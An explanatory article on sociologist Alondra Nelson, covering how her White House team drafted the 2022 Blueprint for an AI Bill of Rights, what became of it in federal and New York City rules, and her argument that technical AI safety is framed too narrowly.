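# Alondra Nelson on AI: governing by rights, and the case against a narrow idea of AI safety

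## Who is Alondra Nelson, and how did she come to write an AI Bill of Rights?

Alondra Nelson is an American sociologist who studies how science and technology affect people's rights and standing in society. She holds a chair at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, New Jersey, and directs its Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab. Between 2021 and 2023 she worked in the White House, where she led the team that wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (the Blueprint), a non-binding document of five principles about what people should be able to expect when an automated system affects them. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published it on 4 October 2022. OSTP advises the president and cannot make binding rules for companies.

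Her views carry weight largely because of that office. Many statements of AI ethics already existed in 2022, and Nelson has never presented hers as new. But Alex Engler, who then researched algorithms at the Brookings Institution, said in Hendrix's *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) that such a statement is "fundamentally different when the White House does it". Her later honours include a place on *Time*'s first list of the most influential people in AI and a seat on a United Nations advisory body (Hendrix and Tucker, *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson*, 2026).

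Nelson came to AI without a formal degree in science or engineering, as she pointed out in an Oxford podcast, Nelson and Green's *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (2026). Her first degree was in anthropology, and her department required students to take physical anthropology, archaeology and linguistics as well as the study of culture. She credits that training with her habit of looking at a science and the society around it together.

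### The terms of the argument

AI safety is the research field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, mostly through technical work on the models. Much of this work concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on the goals or values that people intend it to have. A sociotechnical approach studies an AI system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it. Nelson takes this approach, and her proposal, which she calls thick alignment, would widen alignment to include that social context.

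Governments can base AI governance on risks or on rights. In a risk-based approach, they sort AI systems by how likely and how severe their harms are, and set duties to match. In a rights-based approach, they start with what people are entitled to when a system affects them, and use that to decide what the system's builders and users must do.

A risk-based regulator of the software landlords use to screen tenants would first decide how dangerous that kind of software is. The maker would have to test and document it if it fell into a high-risk category, but do very little if it fell into a low-risk one. A rights-based regulator would start with the applicant, asking whether she knows that software scored her, whether her race lowered the score, and whether she can reach a person who can correct a mistake. The regulator would base the landlord's and the maker's duties on those questions.

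The think tank Brookings (2022) called the Blueprint a rights-based framework, and the label fits, though the two approaches are closer in practice than their names suggest. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked on the document as an adviser to OSTP, described a two-part test to Hendrix. The Blueprint covers automated systems of every kind, whether or not anyone calls them AI, but only where they affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. So its drafters also considered the stakes, but judged them by the effects on people, not by the type of technology.

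### What she brought from earlier work

Nelson came to AI through genetics. Scientific American, reporting her appointment in 2021, noted her research on racism in science and medicine and her writing on gene editing and consumer genetic tests. Her official biography in the White House's *President Biden Announces OSTP Leadership* (2022) singles out her book *The Social Life of DNA*. She told Green that human genetics led her to think about big data and then about AI. She said that to write about sickle cell anaemia, she had to understand the genetics, the history of the field and what was happening in the affected communities.

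Software raises similar problems. In 2021, Nelson and her OSTP colleague Eric Lander listed failures of AI, including health care algorithms that understated the severity of kidney disease in African Americans and so kept people from getting transplants. This problem is more about race in medicine than about computing. In a public talk at the University of Virginia, *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson*, she made the same point with older technology. Engineers modeled crash-test dummies on male bodies, researchers tested drugs almost entirely on men, and both treated the results as valid for everyone. Similarly, a hiring program trained on the résumés of successful computer scientists up to 2010 would learn that computer scientists are men.

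Her other early theme is access to technology. In the late 1990s American officials and researchers began to speak of a "digital divide" between people who had computers and people who did not. Nelson's essay "Future Texts" (2002) objected that this idea overemphasized access to technology as a cure for inequality and neglected causes that are not technical. Looking back on the essay with Green, she said the phrase "digital divide" had become almost a self-fulfilling prophecy. It divided people into haves and have-nots and left researchers with little curiosity about those who had reasons for using some technologies and refusing others.

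Her example was New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, where well-meaning reformers filled schools with computers. By her account, the pupils concluded that nobody cared enough about them to send teachers. She named no particular study, so the story is better taken as an illustration than as proof. But it explains a good deal about the Blueprint. Someone who thinks computers alone are not enough to educate pupils is likely to ask what else people need when a bank or a hospital adds an algorithm, and one of the Blueprint's answers is a person they can reach.

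### Her offices and dates

On 15 January 2021 the incoming Biden administration named Nelson to a new post, OSTP deputy director for science and society, in a press release kept as the American Presidency Project's *President-elect Biden Announces Key Members of his White House Science Team* (2021). She was then president of the Social Science Research Council, a non-profit research body, and had earlier been a professor of sociology and dean of social science at Columbia University. Introductions at public events often call her the former director of OSTP, which is less exact than the official papers.

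In her speech at the announcement, included in the American Presidency Project's *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by White House Science Team Nominees*, Nelson already outlined the Blueprint's argument. She called science "a social phenomenon" and said that people who design or program a device are making human choices. She said she had always tried to understand the people who are absent when others choose the inputs, "but who live with the outputs nonetheless".

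Lander, OSTP's director, resigned on 7 February 2022 after a White House investigation found that he had broken the administration's workplace policy, as Scientific American's *Two Scientists Will Replace U.S. Science Adviser Eric Lander* reported. Nine days later the White House announced that Nelson would "perform the duties of director" until the Senate confirmed a successor. Francis Collins, the former head of the National Institutes of Health, took over Lander's other role as science adviser. The Senate confirmed Arati Prabhakar as Lander's successor that September. Nelson was still performing the duties on 22 September, according to OSTP's *Statement of Dr. Alondra Nelson on the Confirmation of Dr. Arati Prabhakar* (2022). The University of Oxford's profile page, *Alondra Nelson*, dates her tenure from February to October 2022.

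She therefore ran the office during most of the drafting, but she signed the Blueprint's accompanying statement as deputy director, with her colleagues Sorelle Friedler and Ami Fields-Meyer. Four months later she told Axios, in *OSTP official Alondra Nelson to step down* (2023), that she would leave on 10 February 2023 and return to Princeton. She said she hoped Congress would pass laws governing AI.

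### Why OSTP asked the public

The idea of setting out principles for AI predates the Biden administration. In the UVA talk, Nelson traced it to Obama-era papers on big data, AI and civil rights, and to guidance from the first Trump administration that AI should respect democratic values. She wanted to work out what "democratic values" would require in practice.

Nelson explains the public consultation, the unusual part of the process, by the pandemic. OSTP's staff had to make science policy at a time when many Americans did not trust science or government. Researchers had produced a vaccine in less than a year, but she thinks officials explained it badly, telling people how it worked when they should have started with what people feared and why. Meanwhile, videos of facial recognition failing on some groups of people were spreading on social media. She told Green that OSTP's experts had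 usually written memos for other experts in the White House. She and her colleagues decided they had to involve the public and write in words the public could follow.

She gave these recollections after leaving office. In 2021 she and Lander gave a plainer reason, that technology can work for everyone only if everyone is included, and did not mention the pandemic. Still, trust was part of her job at the time, and her White House biography of February 2022 credits her with helping to carry out a presidential directive on restoring trust in government through scientific integrity. Her later account is probably fair, though tidier than the original thinking.

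### How the consultation worked

Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that people at OSTP had already been thinking about the project when he joined in May 2021. The public part began on 8 October 2021, when *Wired* published Lander and Nelson's *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (2021). The article proposed some possible rights and gave an address where anyone could email OSTP. Nelson's team expected a huge number of messages and got fewer, though she suspects that the White House spam filter blocked many.

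On the same day, OSTP issued a formal request for information about biometrics, the technologies that identify people or infer things about them from their faces, voices or movements. The request stayed open until 15 January 2022 and drew 130 written responses. A little over a third came from business, 29% from advocacy groups and foundations, and about a fifth from universities, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. gov't gets an earful on biometric data policy*.

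In November 2021 OSTP held six online panels with outside organisations such as the Mozilla Foundation and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The topics were consumer rights, criminal justice, equal opportunity, democratic values, social welfare and health care. OSTP also ran two listening sessions on biometrics, which about 300 people attended. Nelson said in the UVA talk that her team copied the format from Food and Drug Administration hearings, where anyone may speak for up to two minutes. She remembered several such sessions, held at different times of day to suit different time zones. The schedule in OSTP's *Join the Effort to Create a Bill of Rights* (2021) has one listening session in the late afternoon and one in the evening, and all six panels during working hours on weekdays.

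The least formal channel was what the team called office hours. Everyone on the team had to keep two hours free each Tuesday to talk to whoever asked, including company staff, academics, rabbis and high school students. They did this for almost a year before there was a draft.

OSTP also consulted federal agencies, out of public view. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that the office was in constant contact with them during the drafting and tested ideas on them to see whether the guidance would be useful. He said it also took time to make sure everyone in the government was comfortable with the text.

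### How far the public shaped the text

In *Listening to the American People*, its own record of the process, OSTP says that people across the country "played a central role in shaping" the Blueprint. Nelson calls the document a distillation of all those conversations. Venkatasubramanian also says that the engagement informed and guided the work, but he helped to write the document and is no more independent than she is. An outside institute analysed part of the input in Olszewski, Van Pay and colleagues' *Synopsis of Responses to OSTP's Request for Information* (2022). But OSTP commissioned that analysis, which deals only with biometrics and came out seven months before the Blueprint.

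The *Wired* article is better evidence that the frame was in place from the start, because it appeared before anyone had replied. Lander and Nelson suggested four rights: to know when and how AI influences a decision about your civil rights, to be free of AI that nobody has audited for accuracy and bias, to be free of pervasive or discriminatory surveillance, and to have recourse if an algorithm harms you. All four have close counterparts among the principles that OSTP published a year later.

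The final principles add to that first list a right to opt out of an automated system, where appropriate, and deal with a person, and a say in how others use data about you. Both match what OSTP heard. In OSTP's summaries, speakers on the equal opportunity and social welfare panels asked for a way to opt out and turn to a human process. According to Biometric Update, the main message of the biometrics comments was that individuals should control their own data. The panels and comments may not have caused the additions, since these ideas were common among people who worked on AI policy and the agencies may also have pressed for them.

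OSTP also rejected some of the input. Many respondents to the biometrics request objected that the office had ignored the accepted definition of biometrics and looked at anything with a similar effect on people. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that such definitions are always contested because the people arguing over them have a stake in the result. The drafters continued to focus on effects, and applied the same reasoning to AI as a whole.

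The consultation, then, seems most likely to have tested and widened a list OSTP already had. It is harder to judge how well it reached people not represented by an organisation. The published lists of respondents and meetings include private individuals and the youth group Encode Justice, but most of the entries are companies, trade associations and advocacy groups. Speakers on the criminal justice panel had recommended paying communities for their input, and asking for it before anyone builds the technology.

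## What does the Blueprint ask for, and what became of it?

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) covers automated systems that could affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. It defines "automated" broadly, to include any system, software or process that uses computation to make decisions, help people make them or otherwise interact with the public. A scoring formula in a spreadsheet can therefore qualify, just as a neural network can. Web hosting, data storage and similar background services do not count unless they influence decisions.

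Software that screens mortgage applicants clearly passes this test. It helps a bank decide who gets a loan, and OSTP listed both credit and housing among the opportunities it wanted to protect. According to the White House's *Applying the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, protective measures should be proportionate to the harm or the risk of harm. A refused mortgage can keep a family out of a home, so by this standard the bank should take strong protective measures.

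### The five principles, applied to a mortgage

Suppose the software turns down a self-employed woman for a loan. Under the principle of safe and effective systems, before she applied, the bank should have consulted the people the software would affect, tested it in conditions close to real use, and compared it with the loan officers who previously made these decisions. It should have been ready to drop the software if the officers did better. It should also keep monitoring the results and let outsiders evaluate them. As an example of what goes wrong, OSTP cited a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of hospitals used. An independent study found that it performed worse than its designer claimed and raised false alarms. The applicant could look for the bank's published evaluation and ask whether anyone had tested the software on self-employed people.

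To protect her from algorithmic discrimination, the bank should test whether the software disadvantages any protected group, such as people of a particular race, sex or age. It should also look for proxies, which are data that stand in for such a trait, as a postcode can for race in a segregated city. If the bank finds a disparity, it should try other models or data and choose the version that does the least harm. OSTP cited a loan system that was much more likely to charge people higher prices to refinance a student loan if they had attended a historically Black college, even after researchers controlled for other credit factors. An applicant who suspected something similar could check the bank's published test results and complain under existing laws against discrimination in lending. OSTP wanted banks to go further than those laws and consider groups such as rural residents and people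 in persistent poverty.

Data privacy limits what the bank may use in the software. The bank should collect only the data it strictly needs to judge the loan, and should ask the applicant again before using it for anything else. OSTP treated personal finance as a sensitive domain, where the bank should conduct an ethical review before using data in a way that might deprive someone of an opportunity. The applicant could see what data the bank holds about her and who has access to it, and could correct mistakes. She could also withdraw her consent, and the bank would then, as far as the law allows, delete her data and remove it from any model built on it. This could be expensive, since removing one person's data from a model may require retraining it.

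Under the notice and explanation principle, the bank should tell her in plain language that it used software, who is responsible for the software and why it refused her. The reasons have to be accurate, and detailed enough for her to decide whether to appeal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal and, if they used a credit score, the main factors that lowered it, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. OSTP quoted the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as saying that lenders owe applicants a specific explanation even when they use an algorithm they do not understand.

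The last principle is a human alternative. The applicant should be able to opt out of the software "where appropriate", and to appeal to a person if it rejects her. The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback* explains what makes an appeal effective. If a loan officer overrules the software, the bank should enter the new decision in every part of its system, undo the consequences of the old one and take steps to prevent the same error. In one case OSTP cites, a hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. She tracked down the mistake, but the doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.

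### A White House document that is not government policy

If the bank ignored all this, the applicant could rely only on the laws that already existed. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About This Document* states that the Blueprint is non-binding and "does not constitute U.S. government policy". It changes no law and creates no right enforceable in court, and a company that follows it might still be breaking the law. American Banker's *What the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights means* told bankers that the document was unenforceable but showed how the administration wanted them to treat consumers.

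Lander and Nelson had proposed stronger measures in *Wired* a year earlier. The government could refuse to buy products that failed to respect the rights, require its contractors to comply, or adopt new laws and regulations. Litigation Conferences suggested that the administration settled for a white paper because it saw how hard it would be to pass a bill in Congress. That is a guess, but OSTP could not have bound companies on its own.

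### What the critics said

Supporters and sceptics both noticed the lack of enforcement. In Common Dreams' *AI Bill of Rights* (2022), Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, called the Blueprint an important step and said that everyone who develops or deploys AI should commit to its expectations. But Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) argued that some companies were deploying AI as fast as they could, and that they "effectively rule out the possibility that voluntary guard rails might work".

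Nelson did not present the document as a substitute for law. In *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology*, Nelson (2022) said it should empower Americans to "expect better and demand better" from technology. In their launch statement, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer imagined project managers using it as a checklist, parents using it to question schools, and policymakers turning it into law. These are realistic uses for a white paper, but they do not help the mortgage applicant much, because the bank can ignore her when she demands better.

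The latitude the Blueprint gives police and national security agencies is harder to defend. In its disclaimer, OSTP says that telling people about an automated system may be inappropriate in law enforcement, where it could reveal sources or methods, and it refers to defence and intelligence agencies' own AI principles. Yet in her launch remarks Nelson spoke of parents jailed after facial recognition misidentified them. OSTP's answer was that police and other agencies remain subject to the courts and to existing privacy and civil liberties oversight. It also wanted a person to consider high-risk decisions, such as criminal sentences, before they take effect. But someone arrested because of a false match may never learn that software was involved, and so may not know what to challenge.

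Engler, the Brookings researcher, judged federal agencies' early follow-up uneven. Nelson and colleagues had themselves called the agencies' first commitments "only a down payment". Officials told Axios they expected enforcement to come sector by sector, with the health department looking at AI in health care and the housing department at discrimination in housing prices. That approach made some unevenness likely, because people's protection depended on which agency was responsible and how much its officials cared.

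Businesses worried about cost. The US Chamber of Commerce warned that some recommendations could make American companies less competitive. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, also had reservations, but said in the group's *Initiative counters discrimination in education, employment, housing, health* that the White House was right to focus on data that make it harder to find a job or a home. In the mortgage example, the money would go to consultations, outside evaluators, and staff to hear appeals. OSTP had anticipated such worries, arguing that strong safety rules for cars had not stopped manufacturers from innovating. Its rule of proportion also means that a company whose software does little harm should have few obligations.

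In January 2023 two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Frank Lucas and James Comer, complained to OSTP that the Blueprint conflicted with the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST was about to publish its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that Congress had asked for. The Blueprint does start from people's rights, while the NIST framework starts from an organisation's risks. But OSTP had described the framework as one way to put the Blueprint's principles into practice, and since both are voluntary, they could not impose conflicting legal duties on companies. The complaint is stronger as a worry that the two documents sent confusing signals.

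### Into federal rules and out again

Some of the Blueprint's influence is well documented. The research institute Data & Society (2023) reported that by September 2023, a California executive order had directed state agencies to build on it when writing guidelines for generative AI, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had incorporated the Blueprint's principles into a framework for its own AI.

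The strongest evidence of the Blueprint's influence is President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. In it, Biden told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies operate, to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. The order names the Blueprint and the NIST framework as the sources of several of these practices, including public consultation, notice, checks for algorithmic discrimination, and human review of adverse decisions. Upturn (2023), a non-profit that works on technology and justice, also compared the order with the Blueprint on discrimination, noting that Biden had directed agencies to use their existing powers against discrimination by automated systems.

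OMB issued the rules on 28 March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the practices or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. For AI that affects rights, they had to consult affected communities, reduce unjustified disparities, notify people harmed by a decision, give them a way to appeal, and offer an opt-out where practicable. These rules were the closest the Blueprint came to being binding, but they covered only the government's own AI, so a private mortgage lender had no new obligations to its applicants.

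President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told OMB to revise its memorandum. OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, that April. Agencies must still test what the memorandum calls high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, keep people in charge of it and offer a way to appeal. But OMB dropped the separate duties to reduce algorithmic discrimination and to offer an opt-out. The Blueprint had no legal force, so nobody had to revoke it. It remains on an archived copy of the Biden White House website, under a notice that the material is "frozen in time".

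### Later bills with similar aims or names

Senator Edward Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in 2024 and again in 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would ban algorithms that discriminate in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and health care. Companies would need independent evaluations before they deployed an algorithm for these decisions and further assessments afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and individuals could enforce the law. This would be a large change for the mortgage applicant, because she could sue.

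The bill shares several of the Blueprint's aims, but its drafters may not have taken them from there. Members of Congress had proposed mandatory impact assessments for algorithms in the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, three years before the Blueprint, and civil rights groups had pressed Congress and the White House for similar protections. It is at least as likely that the bill and the Blueprint drew on a common source as that the bill borrowed directly from the Blueprint.

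Florida's "AI Bill of Rights" resembles the Blueprint more in name than in content. Governor Ron DeSantis championed the bill, which passed the state Senate 35 to 2 in 2026 and died in the House. It dealt largely with chatbots and children, including parental consent for minors who use AI companions. It would also have given people a right to know when they are talking to a machine and limited the sale of personal data, which overlaps with the Blueprint on notice and privacy. It had nothing like the tests for discrimination that are central to the Blueprint. The phrase "AI bill of rights" seems to have spread across party lines, but that is weak evidence that Nelson's ideas have spread too.

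### What happened when a city made such duties law

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021, before the Blueprint came out, but the law is the best available test of whether duties like the Blueprint's work once they are binding. It covers software that employers use to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may not use such a tool unless it has been audited for bias and they have given the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary online. Enforcement began in July 2023, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

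That autumn, researchers working with 155 students at Cornell University checked how employers were complying, for the paper *Null Compliance* (2024). Acting as job seekers, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then verified the findings and invited employers to correct them. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

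The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have sent notices only to people who applied, and the students did not apply. More importantly, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can use the same program and only one be covered, depending on how each describes its decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders who find no audit cannot tell whether an employer is exempt or breaking the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance."

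The published audits looked suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a bad result could help someone sue under federal law, so an employer may find it safer to publish nothing.

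The city did little to find out. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same 32 companies where city officials had found one. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. Officials had also failed to consult the city's technology office. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

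Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, called the law "absolutely toothless" in SHRM's *New York City AI Law*. *Null Compliance* is slightly more favorable, suggesting that the law might make employers consider what their tools do. One company told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, but the researchers could not tell whether discrimination had gone up or down.

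One of their proposed remedies is to cover any system that turns data about job seekers into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. The Blueprint's definition, which includes any system that helps people make decisions, would close the same loophole but leave others open. OSTP asked organisations to publish their evaluations "whenever possible" and to offer an opt-out "where appropriate", and New York's experience suggests that many companies would decide that publishing was not possible and an opt-out was not appropriate. To turn the Blueprint into law, a legislature would have to replace those phrases with firm duties and fund an agency able to check compliance.

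## Why does she think AI safety is framed too narrowly?

In July 2023, five months after leaving the White House, Nelson published an editorial in *Science* called "AI safety on whose terms?" with Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarised it as an argument against a narrow technical approach. He and Nelson wanted more research on the wider systems of people and institutions in which AI operates.

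### The argument of the editorial

The editorial's summary and what Nelson and Lazar have said since suggest three premises. The first is that harm from AI depends on how people use a model, who profits from it and who has power over whom, as well as on the model itself. The second is that technical work on the model cannot settle who bears the risks, who sets the priorities or whether anyone should build the system. The third is that people disagree about those questions because they hold different values, so engineers have no special authority to answer them. Nelson and Lazar conclude that a mostly technical field is too narrow to decide what counts as safe.

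For example, engineers can measure how often the bank's mortgage software wrongly rejects applicants, and can probably reduce that rate. But they can't use the error rate to determine whether self-employed people should suffer more of the mistakes than salaried people, or whether the bank should use software to decide on loans at all.

Lazar still wants engineers involved. At a Stanford workshop in November 2023, he said the best hope was to combine deep technical work with an equally strong understanding of incentives and power (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*).

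There is some evidence that a small group has set the field's priorities. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA, told the workshop that AI safety had become a community with its own terminology and source texts. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and much of its research comes from AI companies or from non-profits that effective altruists fund. AI Frontiers' *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* describes a widespread assumption in the field that the world would be safer with fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one, because they could coordinate more easily and governments could oversee them better. That is a judgement about who should hold power, and it requires more than technical expertise.

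Companies also have an interest in keeping safety technical. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge argue that safety tests and alignment techniques can steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. One of their examples is Anthropic, which responded to a California bill in 2024 by citing the immaturity of AI testing as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. Even a test that works well can leave the important decisions to the company that runs it, and Yew and Judge do not say that the tests fail to protect people.

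Technical safety research has also produced an argument for including more people. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Simon Zhuang studied what happens when someone cares about several things but gives a machine a goal that covers only some of them. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a machine that keeps optimising will eventually leave the person arbitrarily badly off, because it takes resources from whatever the goal omits. At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell replaced the one person with many, each of whom cares about something different. By the same proof, anyone whose concern is left out of the goal is made worse off, rather than just missing the benefits.

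Suppose a website has ten hours of moderation a day to divide between posts in English and posts in Somali, and each group's welfare is the natural logarithm of its hours. An even split gives each group a welfare of about 1.6. A system that maximises only the English speakers' welfare will keep moving time to English. The Somali speakers' welfare drops to −2.3 when they have a tenth of an hour left and −6.9 when they have a thousandth, and it can fall without limit. The proof assumes that the things people care about are independent, and members of the audience doubted that this is true of real systems. If better moderation in English also helped the Somali speakers, they might not lose out. Still, the result supports Nelson's view that excluding people is itself a safety problem. It also suggests that the technical field is less narrow than she thinks.

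### Thin and thick alignment

Nelson calls the technical task of encoding values in a model "thin alignment". In an Oxford lecture in October 2023, she set out her alternative, "thick alignment". According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, she defined it as sociotechnical analysis that describes an AI system in its context, including its uses, the incentives around it, power and meaning. She said that such work would "both reflect and constitute human values". On this view, people partly work out what they value by arguing about what a technology is for, rather than starting with a finished list of values for engineers to encode. Nelson wants the people a technology affects to take part in that argument. The Oxford summary gives the Blueprint, with its year of consultation, as an example.

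The name comes from "thick description", a term the anthropologist Clifford Geertz took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a boy's face might be that one eyelid closed. A thick description would include whether he was twitching, winking at a friend or making fun of someone else's wink, which an observer can tell only by knowing the people involved. Geertz thought that anthropologists should study *in* a village, and not just study the village. Nelson similarly thinks that researchers cannot judge a model without knowing what its outputs mean to the people who use it.

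Her main example is the companion chatbot. She told Green that young people were becoming "besotted" with chatbots, which in some cases led to self-harm or suicide. She said these chatbots were aligned to some degree and had probably been through some minimal safety testing while their makers raced to release them. Developers had checked that a range of inputs gave fairly reliable outputs, but people then used the chatbots for therapy and company. Nelson thinks developers should have expected this because it is a very human thing to do.

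She was guessing about the tests and did not name a product, so her example does not show that any particular chatbot passed a good test and then hurt someone. A technical researcher could also reply that the tests were too limited, and that developers could simulate months of conversation with a lonely fifteen-year-old and train the model to respond better. This is a fair reply, but someone must first realise that lonely teenagers will use the product, and must have the authority to delay its release while the tests run. Tests also cannot settle whether a company should sell artificial friends to children.

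Nelson says that with thick alignment, people would at least have thought about such harm beforehand, though she does not promise that they would have prevented it. Her essay *Field Theory* (2026) is more specific about what social scientists could contribute. They can find precedents for things that seem new, trace connections between individual lives and large institutions, and concentrate on the people a technology affects most.

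### A genome programme for AI

In a 2025 column for *Science*, Nelson proposed organising this work through an ELSI programme for AI. The name comes from the Human Genome Project, the public effort to map human DNA, which set aside significant funding in the 1990s for research on its ethical, legal and social implications. Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* lists the proposed programme's four principles as ethics research integrated with the technical work, sustained funding, community engagement and rigorous gathering of evidence.

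She told Green that ELSI proved its worth when a Chinese researcher edited human genes. The programme did not stop him, but scientists had discussed the ethics for so long that the international community condemned him almost immediately. After a young person's suicide, by contrast, people still argue about whether to blame the chatbot or the child. The comparison is helpful but limits what she can claim for ELSI, because the quick condemnation came too late to protect anyone in that experiment. The cases also differ because everyone knew what the researcher had done, whereas a chatbot's part in a suicide can be hard to establish.

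Making Science Public points out the further difficulties that private companies control AI and develop it quickly, and that many of the important choices are mathematical. People at a public meeting can discuss whether to "snip" a gene more easily than they can discuss what a model should optimise. Most public engagement with AI therefore deals with uses and interfaces, and leaves the design of the model to experts.

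Nelson concedes part of this. She told Green that genome research was less commercial than AI and that its scientists felt a duty to explain themselves. She thinks AI needs regulation but did not expect it soon in the United States, so she appealed to companies' concern for their brands. That seems a weak substitute for ELSI's original arrangement, in which the project being studied was publicly funded and paid for the study. A company that dislikes the findings of a similar programme for AI could stop cooperating.

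### Who gets to define the future

Nelson returned to the question of who sets priorities on 22 October 2026, when she discussed the manifestos of technology investors in the talk that Hendrix and Tucker hosted. Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that Peter Thiel helped to start, has one on its website called "What Happened to the Future". It recalls a 1958 design for a nuclear-powered car and the commercial space flights that Arthur C. Clarke expected in 1968. According to Nelson, the firm believes such things never arrived because people lost their nerve.

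She offered public policy as a better way to imagine the future. *Manifestos, policy and who owns the future* (Stewart-Weeks, 2026) quotes her definition of policy as "an articulation of a desired future state". For example, a city that requires pavements is planning for a future in which people walk to a corner shop and meet their neighbours. Policy also usually comes with hearings and comment periods, and a government can revise it as a company revises software, while a manifesto shuts down discussion. She presented the Blueprint as a picture of the future for the public as well as for investors. She said the news showed every day that its first principle, safe and effective systems, was still unmet.

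The contrast makes policy look better than it is. Organised groups dominated the published lists of people OSTP consulted, and many rules get much less public discussion than the Blueprint did. The Blueprint was also rather like a manifesto, since it described a better future and relied on others to bring it about. But Founders Fund can pay for the future it wants and most of the people OSTP consulted cannot, which is a good reason to worry about who sets the priorities.

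### What she does not claim

Nelson sees value in technical work. The Oxford summary describes encoding values in AI as "a challenging and important endeavour", though the words may be the summariser's. She was clearer in *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), where she called it "really important" to have red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. She had just published a paper with about 30 others on how independent researchers could detect flaws in powerful AI systems. She worried that fixing companies' products would take up all of researchers' attention.

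She also does not deny in these interviews that AI could cause human extinction. The AI policy group she started in 2023 with colleagues from Google DeepMind includes people who are very concerned about it. She objects to how the subject reached the public. She told Green that companies released a powerful product while the public heard that it might kill everyone and that nobody would pause. She blames well-meaning scientists for not seeing how much fear and distrust this would create. As she says, surveys show that mistrust of AI in the United States and Britain is high and has grown since 2022, but they cannot show how much of it comes from talk of extinction rather than from worries about jobs or from using the products.

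She was also a senior adviser to both editions of the best-known official review of the science, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Senior advisers review a draft, and the report does not necessarily represent any one contributor's views. The second edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the first covered. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, explained that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts. The review thus became narrower in roughly the way Nelson criticises, although it kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy.

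### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Others claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a position that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Nelson's argument does not depend on this claim, because technical safety research could be too narrow even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

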